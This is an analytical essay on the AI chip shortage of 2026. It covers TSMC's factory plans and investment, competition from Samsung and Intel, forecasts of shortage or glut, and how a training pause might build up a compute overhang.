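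Packaging is still the easiest step to expand, because companies other than TSMC can do it. Nvidia has used Amkor to package H200s, and Amazon and Google have begun using Intel's EMIB packaging for some of their chips. Wei said he welcomed the competition because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. But customers were also short of testing machines, and TSMC was moving money between packaging, testing and wafer production as the bottleneck changed.

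### The factories TSMC is building

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned level. In April 2026 it made an exception for N3, and in October it added a fourth factory to its plans:

| N3 factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second factory) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan (additional) | First half of 2028 |
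| Japan (second factory) | 2028 |

Only the first two factories are due to start by the end of 2027, and they will take time to reach full output. 张 also reports that TSMC expects to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027. That should increase the supply of AI chips, because AMD is already moving part of its next accelerator to N2, and because more phone chips will leave N3, freeing capacity there.

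TSMC had nearly 20 new factories under way in October, 13 of them in Taiwan and some of them for packaging, according to 吳 (2026), in *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. In July the company had announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing its total there to $265 billion. The new money will probably pay for four or more factories, but Wei gave no firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market. TSMC can therefore slow down if demand weakens, and the $100 billion is a poor guide to how many chips it will make by any given year.

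TSMC raised its investment budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July. Wei acknowledged that part of the increase only covers higher prices for machines. The company had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, which leaves $19–23 billion for the last quarter, more than it spent in any of the first three. Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to chip output in 2026 and a little in 2027, and that the main increase would come in 2028 and 2029.

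### Whether TSMC has invested too little

Ben Thompson blames the shortage on TSMC's caution. TSMC's investment jumped in 2021 but then stayed roughly level, falling slightly in both 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT came out. Because factories take two to three years to build, those decisions limited how many chips TSMC could make in 2025 and 2026. Investment rose 37% in 2025, to $41 billion, too late to prevent the shortage. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him their bottleneck was TSMC's chips, not power.

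Thompson thinks TSMC is behaving rationally. Nearly all of a chip factory's costs come from building and equipping it, and TSMC has to pay them whether or not customers buy the chips. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, which TSMC counts as $4 billion a year for five years. At full output, the factory takes in $8 billion a year and spends $1 billion on materials and other running costs, leaving a profit of $3 billion. At half output, it takes in $4 billion, but its costs only fall to $4.5 billion, so it loses $500 million. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about the size of the investment and that carelessness would lead to "a big disaster".

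TSMC also has reason to doubt its customers' forecasts, because those customers compete for the same buyers. If Nvidia plans to supply 75% of the market and its rivals plan to supply 40%, their forecasts add up to 115%. In July Wei said he believed that each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks whether its customers' customers are really building data centres, and by October it was sending its own staff to look at sites in the US.

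Thompson thinks this caution moves the risk to the hyperscalers. If TSMC builds too little, he thinks the hyperscalers could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in sales by the end of the decade. Lost sales are harder to see than an empty factory, but they may cost much more.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that chip buyers could easily afford more factories. It describes a "fab capex overhang", meaning that spending on chip factories is tiny compared with what people pay for the chips. TSMC had invested $150 billion over five years, or $30 billion a year. Nvidia used about 20% of TSMC's capacity, so its share of that investment was around $6 billion a year, from which it made $200 billion in revenue. Nvidia's 2025 earnings would have covered three years of TSMC's investment.

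The gap has grown since then. Nvidia's operating profit in the October 2026 quarter was $77.5 billion, more than TSMC's investment budget for the whole year. Nvidia could promise to pay for a $20 billion factory if nobody turned out to need it, and would lose at most about 26% of that quarter's operating profit.

This is a strong argument that money need not limit the supply of chips for many years, but it does not show that money can end a shortage quickly. The $6 billion also leaves out the memory factories, which have been at least as much of a problem. Patel and Dean's own example of gas turbines supports TSMC's caution. Turbine manufacturers expanded massively in the early 2000s because electricity demand seemed about to soar. When it didn't, the excess capacity almost bankrupted them.

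Thompson is probably right that higher investment in 2023 and 2024 would have made the 2026 shortage milder. It is less clear that TSMC should have known this. The first version of N3 had production problems, its main customers were phone and PC companies, and few people were predicting how much computation AI agents would use. His criticism has also weakened since January. The midpoint of TSMC's new budget is 51% above its 2025 spending, compared with 32% for the plan he was writing about. For 2027, analysts expected about $75 billion on average, and some as much as $90 billion. However, in October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40% to 44% without raising its budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

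### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Thompson's remedy is competition. If TSMC feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel, it would build more, and the rivals' factories would add to the total. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced processor wafers. The remaining 10% is close to the 12% that the four designers' accelerators used in 2025, so even a modest expansion by TSMC's rivals could matter a great deal for AI.

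The main obstacle is the time it takes to switch manufacturers. A designer has to adapt its chip to the new factory's process, make test chips, fix the problems and wait for the factory to increase output. Wei said this takes about five years, though he has an obvious interest in customers believing it. Tesla is preparing its AI5 and AI6 chips for both Samsung and TSMC, which suggests that a determined customer can work with two manufacturers at once. Samsung has also begun supplying some chips for Nvidia's data-centre products. But Thompson, who wants more companies to switch, agrees that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. Within one year, Intel can help with packaging, but neither Intel nor Samsung is likely to make many more of the processors at the centre of leading accelerators.

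TSMC seems to respond to competition. When Wei announced the additional Tainan factory in October, he said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. He also said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk plans to build, and that it would have to run any factory it worked with. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain saw the October call as a sign that TSMC was becoming more open about its bargaining power. If TSMC ends up running Terafab, the factory will add capacity but won't compete with TSMC.

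### The machines that print the circuits

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print the finest circuits on a wafer, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Memory makers use EUV machines for their newest DRAM too, so SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron, Intel and TSMC compete for the same supply.

In July 2026 TSMC said it saw no bottleneck that would hold back its expansion. An analyst on the July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether rivals might claim many of the extra machines. Wei did not answer that part of the question. In October TSMC described the supply of equipment as tight, although it had been working with the suppliers well in advance.

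In 2027, a shortage of cleanroom space will probably limit production more than a shortage of chipmaking machines, because a chipmaker with more machines would have nowhere to put them. Machines could become the tighter limit as the buildings now under construction are finished and TSMC, its rivals and the memory makers all start to equip them at about the same time.

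## When supply would catch up, and what would then remain of the overhang

Accelerator supply will probably not catch up with demand before 2028. The date depends on demand more than on factories, because supply is growing about 2.5-fold a year and even a moderate slowdown in demand would end the shortage. Plentiful supply would close much of the gap between price and cost, but leave more chips idle and more factory capacity unused.

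### How to recognise plentiful supply

Supply is plentiful when anyone who can pay the full cost of an accelerator can get one without a long wait. Four signs together would show this:

| Sign | With plentiful supply | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Queues | A customer can rent a cluster within weeks | No small clusters for rent in March |
| Rents | About $1 an hour for an H100 | $2.74 in October |
| Nvidia's gross margin | Closer to that of ordinary chips, well below 70% | 74.8% in the October quarter |
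| Factories | Room on processor, packaging and memory lines | Memory makers and N3 lines full |

In 2026, SemiAnalysis asked every smaller cloud company it knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had taken all their capacity.

The $1 rent is an estimate of what a new chip costs its owner. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, a scenario analysis from Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, adds half the chip's price for the rest of the system and spreads the total over four years, or 35,040 hours. The hourly cost is then:

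(chip price × 1.5) ÷ 35,040 + electricity + other running costs

For a B200 at $35,000, this gives $1.50 + $0.10 + $0.25, or $1.85 an hour. A 10% annual return on the investment would add about $0.60, for a total of $2.45. Because a B200 has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, that is about $1 per H100-equivalent. EconoTimes put the B200's implied rent in late November at $9.52 an hour, nearly four times the full cost.

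Nvidia's margin is the least reliable of these signs, since it was near 75% in late 2024, after the worst H100 shortage had ended. Spare capacity in one kind of factory also doesn't show that supply has caught up. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes a time when weak phone and PC sales had left more than 30% of TSMC's N5 capacity unused. Nvidia could easily get more wafers, but H100s were still scarce because other production steps were full.

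### How soon the leading labs could use up the spare chips

If the labs' computing capacity grows faster than the world's, their share of it rises. After t years, the share is:

starting share × (labs' growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ

Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity. Their capacity grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, so their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in about 2.4 years and passes 80% within five.

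The latest figures change both growth rates. World capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, but only 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. How much capacity this spending buys is uncertain, because computation per dollar usually rises 30% a year, but rents rose in 2026. The table therefore shows the result with and without that 30% gain. All three rows start from the two labs' estimated 18% share at the end of 2025.

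| Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs grow fourfold, world threefold | 24% | 33% | 43% | Early 2031 |
| Latest rates, no gain per dollar | 24% | 32% | 44% | Autumn 2030 |
| Latest rates, 30% gain per dollar each year | 31% | 54% | 96% | Autumn 2028 |

The first two rows are almost the same because slower growth at OpenAI roughly cancels slower growth in world supply. The truth is probably between the second and third rows. In May, Epoch AI expected both labs' computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026. If the labs kept up that pace while world supply grew 2.6-fold a year, they would reach 80% around mid-2029.

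The limit of 80% is a guess. Chinese companies, advertising systems and scientific users will keep some chips whatever the labs offer. The five leading labs together had about 38% at the end of 2025, and if all five grew fourfold a year they would reach 80% by the autumn of 2027. All five are unlikely to grow that fast, because SpaceX is renting out chips that its own lab could have used.

Near the limit, the labs can grow only as fast as world supply. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years at fourfold growth a year, and 4.8 years at 2.6-fold growth. Epoch AI calculates that spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year to keep the whole industry growing fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

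The model assumes constant growth rates, but the labs' own orders affect how many chips factories make. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity is slowing further. The evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

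The model also treats all computing power alike. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than 8-bit computing power did. Labs may therefore need fewer new chips to serve their customers than the model implies, and could use more for training. Finally, the model leaves out how labs divide their chips between training and other work.

### Forecasts of shortage and glut

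Some of the longest forecasts of a memory shortage come from companies that sell memory. These companies include Samsung (The News International, *Samsung sees chip shortage lasting until 2028*, 2026) and two Taiwanese makers of memory products, Adata (Udinmwen, *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*, 2026) and Team Group (Herbst, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, 2026).

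Others expect supply to catch up sooner. *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026) reports a forecast by Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' worries. *AI瓶颈大辩论* (鲍) summarises a September 2026 podcast in which two technology analysts, Ben Bajarin and Jay Goldberg, disagreed about 2028.

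| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | TSMC cannot fully meet demand for two years |
| Investors in memory makers | July 2026 | Possible memory glut by 2028 |
| Adata's chairman | July 2026 | Memory shortage for another decade |
| Samsung | July 2026 | Memory shortage worsens in 2027 and continues in 2028 |
| Ben Bajarin | September 2026 | Worst shortage in 2027; demand 5–10% above supply in 2028 |
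| Jay Goldberg | September 2026 | Glut in 2028 |
| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | Memory gap narrows a lot in 2027; possible downturn in 2029 |
| Team Group's chief executive | November 2026 | Worst memory shortage until mid-2027; balance unlikely before late 2028 |

Memory sellers have an interest in convincing customers and investors that the shortage will be long. The Adata forecast deserves the least weight, because a decade is several times as long as it takes to build a factory. But most of the other forecasters also expect supply to be tight in 2027. Bajarin and Goldberg both say this is because chipmakers committed to large expansions only after receiving long-term orders in late 2025 and early 2026, and new factories take two to three years to build, so most of the added output will arrive in 2028.

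Bajarin and Goldberg disagree about demand. Bajarin expects video, audio and longer chains of reasoning to use up the new capacity. He also thinks the shortage prevents overinvestment, since companies cannot build data centres as fast as they would like. Goldberg points out that every chip boom in the past fifty years ended in a glut. During a shortage, customers order the same chips from several suppliers to be sure of getting some, and cancel the extra orders once deliveries speed up. He expects these cancellations in 2028, just as TSMC, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix bring their new factories into production.

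A small change in demand is enough to decide whether the shortage ends early or late. Nvidia's customers wanted about 18% more in fiscal 2028 than the company expected to deliver. With supply growing 2.5-fold a year, that gap would close in about two months if demand stopped growing, and in a year if demand still grew 2.1-fold a year. Informed people can therefore agree on how much the factories will produce and still put the end of the shortage anywhere between 2027 and the 2030s.

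By the summer of 2026 there was no sign of such a slowdown. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30 billion a year in January to $105 billion in August. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. Growth may have been slowing a little, but the figures are too rough to be sure. The unsold Nvidia servers reported in late November are a weak sign of slower demand, because rents for the B200 and H100 were still rising.

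### Forecasts of slower growth in training

Growth in the largest training runs could slow even without a chip shortage, if developers run out of money. Vladimir Nesov made this case in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He compared the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing power would grow 160-fold in those four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

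The cost of a training system was rising 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to a projected $22–28 billion in 2026. On the same trend it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov found barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable. Once budgets stop rising, computing power can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year.

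A commenter under his post broke growth down by supply instead. For the next three years, the commenter expected these annual increases:

- 1.35-fold in computing power per square millimetre of chip
- 1.65-fold in the area of AI chips that factories make
- 1.5-fold in the share of those chips that one training run uses

Together they give about 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's figure. But the share cannot rise forever, and AI chips can displace only so much other production, so the commenter's long-run estimate was 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56-fold a year. A 1.5-fold annual rise in the share is also much faster than in the past. Since 2020, the computing power behind the largest runs has grown only about a tenth faster per year than the world's supply.

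Nesov's estimate of when budgets would stop rising has become less convincing since he made it. The two leading labs then earned a small fraction of their 2026 revenue, and a $140 billion system in 2028 now looks less extreme. But training runs have grown more slowly than he expected. He thought the 2026 machines could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and by the middle of that year nobody had announced a run even a quarter of that size.

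Construction time may also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* compares xAI's original Colossus, which needs about 300 megawatts, with sites of more than a gigawatt. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after starting construction. Meta's larger Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years. Developers often wait to see how one generation of models sells before paying for a much larger machine, which makes each increase in scale take longer.

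The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more optimistic about supply. It concludes that labs can keep growing in the near term by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's may be possible by 2030. The current trend would lead to a run 10,000 times the size. If world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 1.9 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. The 10,000-fold run would need about 3.5% of them for 100 days at 35% utilisation, and the 100,000-fold run about 35%. The trend could therefore continue, but the larger run would need far more chips than any single developer has ever had.

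*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, defined by the research organisation METR as the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the paper's model, progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms also takes compute. If compute grows at half its former rate on a logarithmic scale, the model's doubling time rises to 14 months.

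OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast implied that its compute would grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that forecast, models would succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. The forecast may be out of date, since OpenAI's revenue has tripled in a year. The delays also assume that compute limits research and labour does not. If that is wrong, AI systems that do research themselves could make progress much faster.

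Another commenter on Nesov's post expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not obviously slow until 2031 or 2032, because researchers would still be learning to use the machines they had.

### Three ways the shortage could develop

The labs could take over the spare chips, factories could make more than anyone needs, or training could stall while companies keep buying chips for inference. The four parts of the overhang would respond differently:

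| Part of the overhang | Labs take the spare chips | Supply overshoots | Training stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | Few | Many, after prices fall | Few while inference demand lasts |
| Chips in other use | Mostly inside the labs | Many, and cheap to divert | Many more than today |
| Price-cost gap | Wide | Mostly closed | Wide if inference demand stays high |
| Factory capacity that could switch | Almost none | Large, including idle lines | Almost none |

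### If the labs take the spare chips

This is the most likely course until 2028, because it is already happening, but it would not end the overhang. If the leading labs held 80% of the world's chips, used half of them for R&D and used a tenth of that half for final training runs, those runs would occupy 4% of world capacity. Most of the rest would be used to serve the labs' customers or run their experiments.

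The change would matter because a lab can reassign its own chips without outbidding anyone. If two labs each had 40% of the world's capacity, either could use up to 20% of the world's capacity for a single run by stopping all its other research. OpenAI could have used about 5% this way at the end of 2025.

A lab could also keep growing its final runs faster than its total capacity for a while after that capacity's growth slowed to the world's rate. If its capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and it wants its runs to grow fourfold, the share of its chips used for final runs has to rise 1.54-fold each year. Raising that share from 10% to 30% of R&D chips would sustain this for about two and a half years and still leave 70% for experiments. After that, each further increase would displace more research.

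GPUs would still sell for far more than they cost to make, though Nvidia might not be the company earning the difference. Factories would have little other production left to convert to GPUs.

### If supply overshoots

People usually compare an oversupply of GPUs to the dark fibre, or unused fibre-optic cable, of the dotcom crash. Prices for cable capacity collapsed, and several telephone companies, including Global Crossing, went bankrupt.

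Matsuoka calculates how fast demand has to grow for new data centres to pay for themselves. He estimates that announced plans would increase the world's capacity about 2.6-fold by 2029, or around 1.4-fold a year. He also assumes that better methods reduce the data a chip must read from memory per token by 30% a year, which lets the same chips produce about 1.4 times as many tokens (1 ÷ 0.7). Demand for tokens must therefore roughly double every year for four years. If the methods improve by only 15% a year, demand needs to grow about 1.6-fold a year.

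Matsuoka's estimate of capacity growth looks too low, since Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold growth in a single year. If that pace continued, demand would have to grow about 3.7-fold a year (2.6 ÷ 0.7). The labs' revenue grew faster than that in early 2026, but hardly any industry has sustained such growth for long. Matsuoka gives a crash a 25% chance, which is reasonable but rests more on judgement than on his cost model.

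In a glut, rental prices would fall a long way before many chips were switched off, because chips cost little to run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. On Matsuoka's assumptions, an H100 costs about 32 cents an hour to run, so its rent could fall by almost 90% from the October level before its owner would save money by switching it off.

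The first idle chips would probably be ones that buyers had ordered but could not install or rent out. Older chips might stay in use longer than they do today. At a site with limited power, an owner normally replaces H100s with newer chips because they do more work per watt. A Rubin chip can read about 2.2 times as much data from memory per watt as an H100. But by Matsuoka's figures, a new Rubin would earn back its price only while an H100 earns more than about 66 cents an hour. Below that, the owner would keep the H100s.

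A crash would make training much cheaper. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $400 million at $1 per H100-equivalent hour and about $130 million at 32 cents, compared with $1.1 billion at the October price. But a crash would also leave the labs and their investors with less money. The situation could then resemble 2020, when chips were available for much larger runs but few companies wanted to pay for them.

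A reserve of chips would also lose value faster than fibre, which can carry traffic for decades. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA chip production* finds that older generations tend to provide less than half of Nvidia's total computing power around four years after they are introduced. By 2032, chips left over from a glut in 2028 would be of little use for the largest runs. The factories would last longer, and their owners could use them to make the next generation of accelerators or go back to making phone chips.

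### If training stalls while inference grows

If funding fell, training could stop growing while chip production continued. Serving customers brings in money within weeks, whereas a larger training run is a bet on a future model. If investors lost confidence in those bets, labs could still rent chips for services that covered their own costs.

The expansion depends on outside money. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that five hyperscalers' spending on chips and data centres would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Labs borrow too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Of this debt, $34.5 billion pays for Google TPUs that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the TPU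 debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the labs' growth in the near term. That seems right, since lenders provided billions even without Broadcom's promise. Under the same contracts, if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold. In a slump, then, the TPUs would probably go on running for someone else and would count as chips in other use.

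Governments or companies could also agree to limit the size of training runs. The overhang would then grow as long as factories kept making chips for inference.

### Whether a pause would build up an overhang

Some opponents of a pause in training argue that chips would become cheaper and more numerous during the pause, and that developers would jump to a much larger model when it ended. Such a jump could be more dangerous than steady growth because people would have less experience with intermediate-sized models.

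Suppose an agreement limited every run to the size of Grok 4's for three years, while world capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, or about 18-fold in total. At the end of 2025, one developer could perhaps have assembled 9% of the world's chips within a year, enough for a run nine times the size of Grok 4's. After three years of growth, the same share would allow a run about 160 times the size of Grok 4's. Without the limit, runs growing fourfold a year would have become 64 times larger. The first run after the limit ended could therefore match or even exceed the old trend.

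AI Impacts looked at other technologies for evidence of whether this happens. One reader expected few of them to build up a hardware overhang, because progress is usually limited by research into the technology itself, which a pause would stop. The reader thought AI might be different because its bottleneck may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This possible difference is a good reason not to rely much on comparisons with other technologies.

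A stronger reply to the overhang argument is that a pause would also reduce demand for chips. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year during a three-year pause, it would grow 3.4-fold in total, and the first training run afterwards could be about 30 times the size of Grok 4's. That is less than half the size it would have reached without a pause.

How much demand would fall is uncertain. Final training runs use only 1% or 2% of the world's chips, so banning larger ones would directly remove few orders. A ban would reduce demand more by slowing the growth of the labs' revenue, which has come partly from each new model being able to do more. You and Bye think revenue would keep growing for some time even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to start using them, but they note that this kind of growth slows after a few years. The overhang would therefore probably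 build up at close to the full rate during a short pause, and more slowly if the pause went on for longer.

More inference chips would also mean more copies of the first new model after the pause. A comment on another AI Impacts post argues that the absolute cost of running a model matters more here than its ratio to the training cost. On that view, a pause adds to the risk mainly by making inference cheap, but inference would become cheap without a pause too.

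Developers could not use the whole reserve as soon as the pause ended. They would need time to learn how to run much larger clusters, prepare the data and fix failures, and they would not want to take all those chips away from paying customers. An agreement could also raise the limit in steps. If it let training runs grow fourfold each year after the pause, they would take more than three and a half years to become 160 times larger.
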